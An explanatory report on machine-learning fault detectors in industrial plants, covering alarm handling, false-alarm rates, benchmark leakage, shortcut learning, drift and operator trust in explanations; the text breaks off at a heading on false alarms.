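# Explaining machine-learning fault detectors to plant operators before deployment

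## Fault detectors, the people who act on them, and what counts as an explanation

A machine-learning fault detector is a computer model that takes sensor readings or camera images from industrial equipment and reports whether the equipment, the process or the product is faulty. Power stations, paper mills, steelworks and electronics factories collect far more measurements than their staff can watch, and a detector can process all of them at once. Engineers train the detector on past recordings from the plant and test it on more of them before anyone uses it live. Many of the most accurate detectors are black boxes, which means they raise an alarm without any usable account of how they reached it. For a plant, an explanation is information given with an alarm that helps a person judge whether the alarm is right and what to do about it.

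*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between anomalies, faults and failures. An anomaly is any significant departure from the equipment's healthy state. A fault is a departure beyond what the plant permits. A failure is a fault that has permanently stopped the equipment from doing its job. If a pump runs unusually fast to meet a demand for more output, that is an anomaly but not a fault. Much of the difficulty with fault detectors arises because many of them detect anomalies, while plant staff want to know about faults.

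### From sensor to repair

*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector built for a 900-megawatt unit at the coal-fired power station in Boxberg, Germany, and reports interviews with five operators about it. A team of four or five operators monitors the unit around the clock. The prototype ran on exported recordings, so nobody acted on its alarms, but the operators' account of their routine shows what would normally follow an alarm.

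Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels in, for example, the system that grinds coal to powder. The detector turns these readings into an anomaly score, which measures how far they are from what it learned as normal. A score above a set threshold raises an alarm. (The prototype showed the score without a threshold. One operator asked the researchers to add a threshold line, preferably an adjustable one, so that nobody would have to keep watching the screen.) The control-room operator then decides whether the alarm is real, which today means going through message logs and signal trends. If it looks real, a field operator walks out to the machine to check for evidence that never reaches the control room, such as the strange engine noises one field operator mentioned. In an example from Dix and colleagues, the field operator finds a clogged roller mill. Field operators record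 such repairs in a log book, which may help a later shift that sees the same pattern.

Other repairs need planning. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes how this works for rotating machinery in the process industry, which turns raw material into products such as paper, metal or chemicals. The alarm goes to an analyst, who follows it up and, if the damage has advanced far enough, writes an annotation and a maintenance work order. Pashami and colleagues point out that for a wind turbine, somebody has to arrange the spare part, transport and crew, and find a time when the weather is calm enough to work on the tower. They also claim that a maintenance system's effectiveness depends much less on the accuracy of its alerts than on what operators do in response. They offer no measurement for this, but it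 is consistent with the process described here, in which people do nearly everything after the detector supplies a number.

### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a fixed alarm limit, which involves no machine learning: a horn sounds if a bearing passes 90 degrees, for example. Anyone who knows the limit knows why the alarm went off, although Boxberg's operators have to look limits up in a separate part of the control system. A limit on one signal cannot detect abnormal combinations of signals, such as a temperature that is ordinary at full load but may be a bad sign at half load. Alarm standards use the word "alarm" more narrowly than machine-learning research does. Under the standard ISA-18.2, as exida's *Alarm Management* summarises it, an alarm must address the operator, indicate a problem and require a timely response. That definition excludes messages meant for a maintenance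 technician and early warnings of slow bearing wear.

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled "healthy" or "faulty", or with the type of fault, and finds a boundary between the groups. Its great advantage is that it can name the fault, but only if its examples included that kind. *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Methods* warns of severe misclassification when a new kind occurs.

Labelled examples are also scarce. Serious faults are rare, and *A Deep Learning-Based Method for Mechanical Equipment Unknown Fault Detection* notes that staff replace key components before they break, which removes the examples a classifier needs. When something does break, an expert has to go through the recording and mark what happened, which takes time and money. Existing records are a poor substitute. *Wind Turbine Fault Detection Through Autoencoder-Based Neural Network and FMSA* tried to check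 a detector against an operator's failure log and found gaps, inconsistencies and failures attributed to a turbine that did not appear in the operating data.

This is why so much industrial work uses models of normal operation, which need no fault examples. The commonest in recent studies is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the readings from those. Engineers train it on healthy operation only, so it becomes good at rebuilding readings that fit together as they do in a healthy machine. Readings that do not fit come back wrong. The gap between what went in and what came out is the reconstruction error: if a bearing temperature of 77 degrees goes in and 71 comes out, the error for that sensor is 6 degrees. (A close relative predicts one measurement from the others and monitors the difference.)

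Somebody then has to turn many errors into one score. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) compares two ways. With $e$ as the list of errors for $n$ sensors, the first is the root mean square error and the second the Mahalanobis distance:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2}\qquad\qquad \text{MD}=\sqrt{e^{T}\Sigma^{-1}e}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the errors on the training data, which shows how much each error varies and how closely the errors rise and fall together. Suppose two sensors' errors each have a variance of 1 in healthy operation and a correlation of 0.9. If both errors are +1, the RMSE is 1 and the Mahalanobis distance is also about 1. If one is +1 and the other −1, the RMSE is still 1, but the distance is about 4.5, because errors that normally move together have moved in opposite directions. The Mahalanobis distance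 can therefore pick up small but unusual deviations, though it is harder to explain than the RMSE.

The district-heating study sets its threshold at the 99th quantile of the scores on the training data, so one healthy reading in a hundred lies above it. With one reading a minute, scores would exceed such a threshold about fourteen times on an ordinary day. To suppress isolated blips, the study adds a counter that rises with each anomaly and falls with each normal reading. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), which uses jet-engine data, instead requires five consecutive windows above the threshold, because a sensor glitch or a sudden load change can cause a brief false alarm.

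Filtering of this kind does not help when conditions stay unusual for longer. In *LSTM VS. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps* (2026), about 93% of alarms matched real faults. The false alarms often fell on days when the pump ran in conditions that the training data covered poorly, which the autoencoder could not distinguish from faults.

### Who has to decide, and how fast

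The control-room operator has the least time. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' body, assumes that an operator needs ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the measurement start to recover. It sets a target of about one alarm per ten minutes and defines more than ten alarms in that time as an "alarm flood". *Alarm Management Guidance* (2014), from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) in the United States, estimates that an operator usually needs at least five minutes to recognise a problem and act. It recommends an automatic response for anything faster and routine surveillance for changes that take more than half an hour. Because the ten minutes must also cover the corrective action and its effect, the operator can spend only a small part of them reading an explanation.

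Field operators work on the same incident. At Boxberg, they study the screens with the control-room operators before going out. Field operators there tend to be the younger staff, who move up to the control room as they gain experience.

Maintenance engineers look much further ahead, since they need to fit repairs around production. Pashami and colleagues cite a study that tried to predict failures in the air systems of city buses up to three months in advance. Vibration analysts, who read the signals from bearings, gearboxes and other rotating parts, judge how bad the damage is and how long the part will last. *Technical Language Supervision for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis in Process Industry* (2021) says the work takes years of training and detailed knowledge of what each machine does. How long an analyst can wait depends mostly on how quickly the damage grows.

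Process engineers deal with quality and efficiency problems, and they too have more time than the operator, according to *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021). That comparison is based on the authors' experience of industrial projects, not a survey. Data scientists build and retrain the detector and don't have to respond to alarms. Retraining a complex model can take hours or days. Detectors that work on camera images add another role, the inspection operator at the end of a production line, who passes or fails each product and may review many images a day.

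### What counts as an explanation

Researchers do not agree on a definition. Pashami and colleagues list several, including the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. A person can easily do one without the other. For example, an operator may know from experience that the detector goes off at every start-up but have no idea why.

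*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN (2022 to 2025), adopts the definition that an explanation is "both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans", where the decision maker is the model. Researchers call the first condition faithfulness. An explanation can meet either condition without meeting the other. A printout of every weight in an autoencoder would be perfectly accurate but useless to a shift team, while a clear sentence about a worn bearing might have nothing to do with what the detector computed.

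People can read some models directly. A short decision tree, for example, is a series of questions about the readings that a person can follow to the answer. For a deep neural network, engineers have to add an explanation afterwards with a separate method, called "post hoc" in the literature. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024) report in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* that fault detection mostly uses post hoc explanations, and they take this as a sign that the field puts performance before readability.

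The autoencoder is somewhere between the two. Nobody can tell from the network why it rebuilt a temperature as 71 degrees, but each sensor has its own error. The Boxberg dashboard could therefore use numbers the detector had already produced to show each sensor's share of the anomaly (its signal contribution) and to plot the sensor's reading against the network's rebuilt value (an expected-signal comparison).

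An explanation may also cover either a single alarm or the whole model. Maged and colleagues used a simulated set of 1,000 samples with ten measurements each. They ranked the measurements by their importance to a classifier, first across the entire set and then for one sample, and the two rankings differed notably. Both can be correct, because a measurement that hardly matters on average can decide a particular case. Kotriwala and colleagues argue that an operator with an alarm on the screen needs an explanation of that alarm. An engineer who is asked to approve the detector has reason to want an explanation of the model as well.

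### Explanation and diagnosis

Knowing why a detector raised an alarm is different from knowing what is wrong with the plant. Maged and colleagues use the example of an overheating machine tool. The explanation of the alarm is that the temperature reading contributed most to it. The diagnosis might be a broken thermostat, a coolant problem or a clogged nozzle, and finding out which may mean stopping the machine. Tang, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, that explanations are evidence of what the model relied on and that engineers should not automatically take them as proof of a cause.

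A system that sorts faults by type may still not diagnose them. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) describes how a model can separate groups of faults by their pattern of errors without identifying the component behind any of them. The Boxberg dashboard similarly groups similar anomalies, and a group helps indicate causes once someone has inspected one of its members and recorded what was wrong. Dix and colleagues want explanations to give operators insight into the state of the process, as well as an account of the model. This is a reasonable aim, but it depends on the abnormal reading being close to the actual fault.

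This can go wrong when a sensor drifts. Suppose the thermometer on a mill bearing slowly loses its calibration until it reads 77 degrees when the bearing is at 71. The autoencoder rebuilds the value as 71, and the score crosses the threshold. The signal contributions point to the bearing temperature, and the expected-signal comparison shows a gap of six degrees. Both explanations accurately reflect what the detector computed, and the readings are odd, but the fault is in the thermometer and the bearing is fine.

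A bearing that really was running hot could have produced much the same display. Telling the two cases apart takes evidence from elsewhere, such as a second thermometer, an oil temperature that should also have risen, or a field operator's reading from a hand-held instrument. Drift is not unusual. *A Multi-Working States Sensor Anomaly Detection Method Using Deep Learning Algorithms* attributes abnormal sensor signals to harsh conditions, poor installation and inadequate maintenance, and the wind-turbine study lists calibration drift among the weaknesses of its autoencoder.

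An engineer interested in bearings would call the alarm false, but the technician who looks after the instruments would call it a genuine fault. The repair is cheap and worth making, since a bad sensor can give wrong readings to the control system as well as the detector. According to the EXPLAIN Project, designers think of the detector and the explanation as two separate models, while operators often do not. An operator who has walked out to a healthy bearing because of a chart may well decide that the whole system is unreliable, even though the chart described the computation correctly and the mistake was to read it as a diagnosis.

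## Why good results on historical data do not settle whether to deploy

The argument for explaining fault detectors starts from the premise that a detector can score well on historical data and still behave badly in the plant. Kotriwala and colleagues point to models that did well on training and test data because of an unknown bias in that data, then failed in use. They conclude that staff cannot take such a model's output on trust and have to investigate further themselves. If good scores guaranteed good performance in use, a plant could simply choose the detector with the best score. Detectors that score well can fail in the plant for several unrelated reasons, and explanations help with only some of them.

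### Rare faults

Suppose a detector judges one hour of data at a time and runs for 10,000 hours, or nearly fourteen months. Ten of those hourly windows contain a fault. The detector catches 95% of the faulty windows and raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy ones. On average that gives 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms and 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9 false ones, so the precision (the fraction of alarms that correspond to a real fault) is

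$$\frac{9.5}{9.5+99.9}\approx 8.7\%$$

Roughly eleven alarms in twelve are false because healthy hours outnumber faulty ones 999 to 1. On a test set with equal numbers of healthy and faulty windows, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct in the plant, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

Accuracy, the share of windows the detector judges correctly, is an even worse guide. This detector is 99.0% accurate, but one that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for bearing faults. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty recording gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

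AUROC does not depend on how common faults are, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but a detector with a high AUROC can still have very low precision when faults are rare. In one test, the AUROC for faults on a bearing's inner ring was above 96%, but to catch 90% of those faults, the model had to raise false alarms on 6.5% of the other recordings. At the fault rate in the example above, it would raise 9 true alarms and about 650 false ones.

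A hundred false alarms in fourteen months is about one every four days. That may be acceptable on a machine whose failure would stop production, but not on each of two hundred pumps. Whether the rate is acceptable depends on what a false alarm costs and how people respond to repeated ones, which a later section covers.

### Leakage between training and test data

The calculation above assumes the 95% and the 1% are correct. They are often wrong because the test was easier than detecting faults in real use. The most common reason is leakage, in which the test data share something with the training data that new data from the plant would not.

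Bearing-fault benchmarks consist of vibration recordings from laboratory rigs, usually with no more than a few dozen bearings, some of them damaged. Researchers cut the recordings into short segments and often assign the segments to training and test sets at random, which puts the same bearings in both. Each bearing has its own vibration signature, so a model can score well on the test set by recognising the bearing and reproducing its label, without learning what damage looks like. In a plant, maintenance crews replace bearings, and the next one to fail may be absent from the training data.

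Earlier studies found that scores fall sharply when no bearing appears in both the training and test sets. But those studies also trained on fewer bearings, which could have caused part of the drop. Vieira and colleagues therefore trained each model once and changed only the test set. The table gives the average AUROC of a neural network that takes the raw vibration signal as input.

| Dataset | New bearings | Same bearings, different load, speed or severity | Unused parts of the training recordings |
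|---|---|---|---|
| University of Ottawa | 87.3% | 90.2% | 99.9% |
| Paderborn University | 54.3% | 86.9% | 98.6% |
| Case Western Reserve University | 63.2% | 100% | 100% |

On the Paderborn data, a model that looked almost perfect was little better than guessing on new bearings. On the Case Western data, a network trained on a single recording of each fault type still scored 100% at telling the types apart on the same bearings under other loads.

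Vieira and colleagues deliberately left these models untuned. With tuning and more training bearings, their best results on new bearings were 93% for Ottawa, 85% for Case Western and 80% for Paderborn. Models can therefore detect faults on unfamiliar bearings, but these results are well below the published figures. A few Paderborn studies seem to have kept training and test bearings separate and still reported high accuracy, including 98.3% in the paper that introduced the dataset. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce those results.

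Leakage can also lead an engineer to choose the wrong model. In a simulation where no valid method could exceed 90.3% accuracy, a leaky test gave scores above that ceiling. The leaky test also scored the model that was better at memorising bearings higher, although a simple decision tree did better on new bearings once training covered at least four. The result was similar on the real Case Western data, where an older method using hand-picked vibration measures beat the neural network by about ten points on new bearings.

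The problem is still widespread. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 and found that eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. All 18 reported results above 94%. The sample is small, and only ten of the papers were chosen at random, but the two earlier reviews that Vieira and colleagues cite had similar findings.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

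A different problem is how researchers have counted successes for detectors that watch continuous sensor data. For years the usual method was point adjustment. *PaAno* (2026) explains that this method counts an entire anomaly as detected if the detector flags a single point within it. One alarm during a fault may be all an operator needs, but point adjustment can also reward random alarms. A detector that raises alarms at random in 5% of all minutes has a 99.4% chance of hitting a fault that lasts a hundred minutes. Point adjustment then credits it with all hundred, while each false alarm counts as only one minute.

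Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, found that random scores could reach an F1 of 0.89 under this rule on synthetic data. (F1 combines precision with the share of faults caught, and its maximum is 1.) Lyu then tested the measures that have replaced point adjustment on 250 recordings from a standard archive. With only one try, the random detector rarely did well on these measures, coming within 10% of the best real detector on at most 11% of the recordings.

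The measures held up less well when Lyu kept the best of several random tries, as a researcher might do by rerunning a model and reporting the best run. On one popular measure, random scores were competitive on a quarter of the recordings with the best of three tries, and on 98% with the best of 41. AUROC was also vulnerable. Measures built on precision were much less affected, because random alarms are right only about as often as anomalies occur, and anomalies made up 0.34% of the data in a typical recording in that archive. A plant comparing suppliers' figures therefore has reason to ask which measure they used and how many runs they tried.

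Historical data can be flawed. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) lists problems with several widely used datasets, such as wrong labels, trivially easy anomalies and unrealistic numbers of anomalies. Some also have a "run-to-failure" bias, where the anomaly is near the end of the file, so a rule that flagged only the last readings would score well.

*Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes better data, from a working distillation plant that researchers disturbed on purpose. They changed heater and valve settings, corrupted sensor signals and added substances such as foaming agents. For most of these experiments, they also made a matching run without the disturbance, and someone experienced in operating the plant marked when each effect began and ended. But faults induced over a few minutes may still differ from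 those caused by months of natural wear.

### Shortcuts

A careful split does not help if the same misleading pattern runs through the whole dataset. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies the fault in the recordings but is otherwise unrelated to it. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions medical models that relied on hospital identifiers instead of signs of disease. If every recorded pump failure in a plant happened in winter, a model might learn to treat cold cooling water as a sign of pump failure.

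In *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) documented a shortcut in data from a high-speed press that makes sheet-metal parts. The task was to tell from a sensor curve whether a run was defective. The press ran at different speeds, which changed the friction and forces, and therefore the shape of the curve, but not the quality of the parts. In the training data, no normal run had the same speed as a defective run, so a model could partly separate them by speed alone. A neural network trained on those runs scored 66% on test data where the shortcut no longer worked, compared with 50% for guessing. In a comparison using runs at a single speed, the same kind of network scored 95%.

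Detectors used in camera inspection can also rely on shortcuts. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined a simple detector that compares each product photo with photos of good products, pixel by pixel. Its F1 was 0.92 on five kinds of product, including bottles, pills and wood. They then switched the software that shrinks the photos to a better method, which smooths the transitions between neighbouring pixels. Few plants would think to retest a detector after such a change, but F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%. The detector had been relying partly on fine pixel-level noise, which the better method removed. The F1 of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85.

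### Change after training

Plants often switch to a new feedstock, fit new parts or alter control settings. A detector trained before such a change still compares new readings with the old normal operation. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) warns that this can cause persistent false alarms until somebody retrains the detector. *Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments* (2026) gives software updates and replaced robots as causes. In the tests reported in *Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-based Anomaly Detection for under-constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (2025), two models that were not updated recognised only about half of normal operation as normal.

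In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on recordings from a water-treatment testbed, in which the abnormal periods are staged attacks. They scored every detector's errors with a version of the Mahalanobis distance and set each threshold so that 1% of normal training data lay above it. On later normal data, scores from four of the detectors exceeded their thresholds 78% to 80% of the time, which would mean alarms for about nineteen hours of a normal day. The fifth detector's scores did so 1.3% of the time. Three of the four failing detectors still had an AUROC above 80%, because attacks continued to score higher than most normal readings. AUROC alone would have made these three detectors look fairly good, even though their alarms were useless.

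Regular updating was not a reliable remedy. Shi and colleagues tested it on fifteen combinations of detector and dataset. Every hour, they recalculated what counted as normal from a recent twelve-hour stretch, pausing when alarms were frequent. AUROC improved in four cases and fell in eleven. A long attack could become part of the new normal, and slow wear in a machine presumably could too. Updating only in cases where the errors had stayed high throughout raised the average AUROC from 75% to 81%, but they picked those cases by looking at complete recordings, which a plant cannot do while it is running.

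Deciding automatically when to update a detector is also difficult. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026) points out that software that monitors data for changes can fail to distinguish a new product from a developing failure. The shift team usually knows when the product has changed, but the detector has that information only if someone connects it to the production schedule.

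The same problem recurs during start-ups and shutdowns. Kotriwala and colleagues note that plants are highly automated in steady production but give operators very little support during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets. A detector trained mostly on data from steady production has few examples of those periods and is likely to raise false alarms in them. If engineers switch it off to avoid the false alarms, operators lose it when they have the least other help.

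### Nineteen detectors on real metal parts

*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (August 2026) gives an idea of how much scores can vary within a single factory task. Szklarzewski, George and colleagues tested 19 image-based detectors on metal parts from a dataset published by Los Alamos National Laboratory. The parts are reflective, and defects such as gouges, nicks and embedded particles can be very small. They excluded one unsuitable tray, which left 1,224 photos, 94 of them showing defects. The photos fell into three groups by colouring, called colour profiles.

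For each profile, they trained every detector on about 300 photos of good parts, chose its threshold on a second set of photos and scored it on a third, mainly by macro F1, the average of the F1 for good parts and the F1 for defective ones. No detector did well on all three profiles. EfficientAD came first on two, with 0.87 and 0.76, and scored 0.72 on the third. PatchCore scored 0.82 on two profiles and 0.50 on the other. CFlow varied most, scoring 0.86 on the first profile and 0.17 on the second. When they pooled all three profiles, the best score was 0.77.

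Small choices in preparing the photos mattered as much as the choice of detector. Converting the photos to greyscale lowered CFlow's score by 0.44 on the first profile and raised it by 0.56 on the second. Higher resolution raised PatchCore's score on every profile but lowered the scores of some other detectors.

The researchers also suspected that some of the "good" training photos were not good. They ran every detector on its own training photos and set aside any photo that at least six detectors flagged. Retraining without those photos raised PatchCore's score from 0.50 to 0.76 on the second profile but lowered DRAEM's from 0.69 to 0.36 on the third. They therefore recommend having experts review flagged photos instead of removing them automatically.

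The test sets were small. The one for the second profile had 49 photos with ten defects, so a single missed defect lowers the share caught by ten percentage points, and some of the variation in results is probably chance. The study also did not test change over time, since each detector was tested on photos from the same trays it had trained on, which if anything makes the test easier than real use. Between 20% and 36% of the test photos showed defects, against 9% in the original collection, so precision would be lower on the production line. The team still put a tool based on such detectors into initial use, with inspectors making the final decision on every part.

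### What an explanation can reveal

Explanation helps most when a model relies on shortcuts. On the press line, Kraus and colleagues used a method that assigns each point on the sensor curve a share of the prediction. It highlighted two stretches in the middle of the curve that, according to an expert, vary with production speed and should not affect the prediction. An explanation can expose a wrong reason but cannot remove it, as they point out, so they retrained the network with a penalty for using those stretches. Its score rose from 66% to 78%. New explanations then showed the network relying on other irrelevant stretches, and penalizing those too raised the score to 82%, still well below 95%.

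This worked because the shortcut was in a visible part of the curve and somebody knew the press well enough to recognise it. Neither condition held for the photo detector that relied on pixel noise. An ordinary heatmap, which colours the pixels that contributed to the score, mostly highlighted the real defects and some of the background. An engineer could easily have approved the detector on that evidence. Kauffmann and colleagues found the flaw only when they also broke the score down by how fine the image detail was. After the software change, blurring the input slightly brought F1 back up to 0.93.

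Bearing signatures are even harder to spot, because the signature and the damage appear in the same vibration signal, so an explanation that pointed to the vibration sensor would look reasonable. Vieira and colleagues examined one network and found that the features it weighted most were similar across recordings of the same bearing but inconsistent across different bearings. But they needed recordings of other bearings to see this, and anyone who has those can test the model on them.

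The main objection to treating explanation as the answer to poor testing is that better tests can reveal the same flaws. On the press line, test scores dropped from 95% to 66% as soon as the test data broke the link between speed and defects. The explanation then helped show why, which is consistent with Maged and colleagues' description of explanation as a debugging tool. Explanation has an advantage when nobody has thought of the right test, since an engineer who has never considered production speed may notice it in a chart. The evidence for explanation in industry also has gaps. Di Bonito, Campanile and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Process Engineering* and found it still exploratory, with several examples based on simulated or borrowed data rather than full-scale processes.

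Other checks address the remaining problems more directly than explanations do. Multiplying the false-alarm rate by the number of healthy hours shows that eleven in twelve alarms are false, which no explanation of a single alarm can show. Explanations of past alarms also cannot show how the detector will react to next year's feedstock. A live trial in which nobody acts on the alarms would show how the detector performs under current conditions and would measure false alarms within weeks. Measuring missed faults would take much longer, since a plant with ten faulty hours in fourteen months may have none during the trial.

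Uncertainty estimates, which give a confidence level for each output, can indicate that the plant has moved outside the conditions in the training data. They are less useful for detecting shortcuts, because a model can assign high confidence to an answer based on the speed of the press. Once a detector is running, an explanation may help a person recognise a change of conditions. For example, if an expected-signal comparison shows twenty sensors shifting together an hour after a change of product, an operator may well suspect the new product before a fault in the machine.

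Explanations that appear only with alarms can't help operators catch faults the detector misses. When the new resizing software made the photo detector miss 26% of defects, the products it missed would have continued down the line with no heatmap for anyone to question. To find such misses, engineers have to run the detector on products they already know are defective.

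## Whether missing explanations keep detectors out of use

Even a detector that performs well on live data is useless if nobody acts on its alarms. A common argument holds that this is what happens to black-box detectors:

1. Staff have to answer for what they do about an alarm.
2. They cannot check an unexplained alarm in the time they have.
3. So they ignore it or switch the detector off.
4. So an accurate detector achieves nothing.

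Derbecker (2026) says in *Industrial AI Starts With Trust. Here's How To Earn It* that AI will help a plant prevent problems only if its engineers believe the advice and can check it. If that is right, a plant has good reason to pay for explanations. But if staff ignore alarms because most are false, or because nobody is assigned to follow them up, the money might be better spent elsewhere.

### ABB's five theses

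In 2021, Kotriwala and colleagues, most of them researchers at the automation company ABB, argued for explanation in five theses about the process industry. The first is that explainability is critical, because plants are wary of risk and many models are black boxes, which is a major obstacle to using them. The second is that staff mostly need explanations of individual predictions, since the model usually advises and a person decides. They also argue that the type of explanation matters, because users have to check the output and choose an action under time pressure, and that explanations should vary with the user and the situation. Last, they argue that plant experts should have tools to correct the model as well as explanations of it.

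Kotriwala and colleagues call these claims theses because they "require further empirical validation". They also cite research that complicates their case. Greater transparency can make people worse at noticing a model's large mistakes, apparently because of information overload, and explanations sometimes don't affect decisions. Their argument depends on operators being short of time, but they knew of only one publication on explainable AI that measured how long people take to understand an explanation.

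Kotriwala and colleagues base their first thesis on an analogy with model-predictive control (MPC), software that predicts how a process will respond and adjusts several valves or heaters together to keep it on target. Operators sometimes lose confidence in MPC and turn it off, and they expect that unexplained machine-learning models "will very likely share a similar fate".

### Responsibility and time

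The easiest premise to accept is that staff are accountable for how they respond. In most industrial uses of machine learning, according to Kotriwala and colleagues, a person remains responsible for the decision, and plant experts must ensure that operations comply with industry standards.

An operator who ignores an unexplained alarm about a coal mill will have to justify that decision if the mill then breaks down, so ignoring the alarm is not necessarily the safe choice. Some operators might prefer to send a colleague to check every alarm, whether or not they understand it. How operators respond depends largely on whether managers are harder on missed faults or on unnecessary shutdowns.

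The premise about time applies more to the control room than to the rest of the plant. Alarm guidance is based on about ten minutes for the whole response, and at Boxberg an operator can spend part of that searching logs and trends. A maintenance engineer with several weeks' warning, however, has time to get the machine inspected.

Staff can also check an alarm without knowing how the detector works. For example, they can use a second thermometer to see whether a bearing is hot. But they may not know which of several hundred signals to check, and a list showing how much each signal contributed to the alarm could save a lot of searching. The time premise therefore supports pointing operators to the right evidence much more than it supports explaining the model in full.

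### Operators who switch off controllers

Kotriwala and colleagues cite *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) for the claim about deactivated controllers. This team, from Honeywell, Saudi Aramco and the University of British Columbia, warns that an operator may turn off even a model predictive controller that works well each time its actions are hard to understand, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift.

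Their example comes from a paper machine, where the steam pressures in two dryer sections control the paper's moisture at two points. After a disturbance, one steam pressure reaches its limit, so the controller cannot bring both moisture readings back to target. It lets the first reading fall below target, which brings the second closer to its target. An operator used to controllers that each handle one measurement may think the software has overreacted.

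Forbes and colleagues suggest remedies that amount to explanations: showing operators where the controller is taking the process, highlighting the limits that keep a measurement off target, and discussing examples of surprising but correct behaviour. Their advice supports ABB's view that understanding affects use. But they are reporting professional experience, and they don't say how often operators switch controllers off or how much the remedies help.

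They also describe operators who react by leaving everything to the controller and blaming it for every problem in the process. An operator who doesn't understand a system may therefore rely on it too much or too little.

MPC has succeeded despite these difficulties. Forbes and colleagues describe it as widely accepted, and Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, in *MPC*, call it the "technology of choice" for controlling processes with many interacting variables and limits. If detectors do fare as MPC has, they may also come into wide use.

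When MPC falls out of use, a missing explanation is only one possible reason. Forbes and colleagues note that its performance declines as feedstock changes and instruments wear, that experts are scarce, and that nobody is clearly responsible for monitoring it. They cite a Japanese survey in which 33% of users named dealing with declining performance as a major problem. *Model Predictive Control*, a discussion in the trade magazine Control Global, adds that operators may disable functions by accident and that people can blame the controller for problems it did not cause.

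The analogy with MPC has another weakness. An operator who distrusts MPC has to intervene because it moves valves, but one who distrusts a detector can ignore its alarms. A plant may therefore count a detector as deployed even though it has no effect, and managers would discover this only by recording what staff did after each alarm.

### What people say about trust

Writers in the trade press disagree about why industrial AI stalls. Derbecker emphasises trust and verification. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (October 2026) links trust to false alerts. Veerappan (2026) argues in *From Sensor Alert To Work Order* that many manufacturers already collect the data, and that what helps prevent downtime is software that automatically turns alerts into work orders.

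A blog post from Augury, which sells machine monitoring, describes maintenance teams that have "quietly stopped acting" on most alerts after too many false alarms. The post attributes this to poor accuracy, but it is an anecdote from a vendor with an interest in that diagnosis. People who argue that missing explanations keep detectors out of use expect the same behaviour, but for a different reason.

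These are opinions about causes, and even a user's stated reason can be hard to interpret. A technician who says "I don't trust it" may want to know how the detector works, or may just remember that it was wrong twice last week.

In *An empirical investigation of trust in AI in a Chinese petrochemical enterprise*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) surveyed users of a deep-learning fault detector. The company had just launched the system to monitor rotating machinery and other equipment. When it raises an alarm, engineers inspect the equipment and decide whether it needs maintenance. In April and May 2020, 206 engineers answered the questionnaire, and 180 of their responses were usable.

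Trust in the system averaged 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, even though Li and colleagues regard such systems as black boxes to ordinary users. They tested three possible influences on trust: senior management's commitment to AI, authoritarian leadership, and trust in the system's promoters, the people who introduced it and trained others to use it. Trust in the promoters had the strongest association, with a standardised coefficient of 0.53, against 0.19 for management commitment and 0.13 for authoritarian leadership. On the 1-to-7 scale, engineers who rated the promoters one point higher tended to rate the system about 0.4 points higher, other things being equal.

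This challenges the idea that people must understand a detector before they will trust it. An engineer who cannot judge the network can rely on their judgement of the colleague who vouches for it. However, Li and colleagues did not measure explanations, so their survey cannot show whether explanations would have raised trust further. They also measured opinions only once, so they cannot rule out that engineers rated the system's promoters more highly because they already liked the system. The company's technical management department helped to run the survey, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

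Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to initial trust, since experience with the system's output may matter more later. Nobody recorded whether the engineers acted on the system's alarms.

### False alarms

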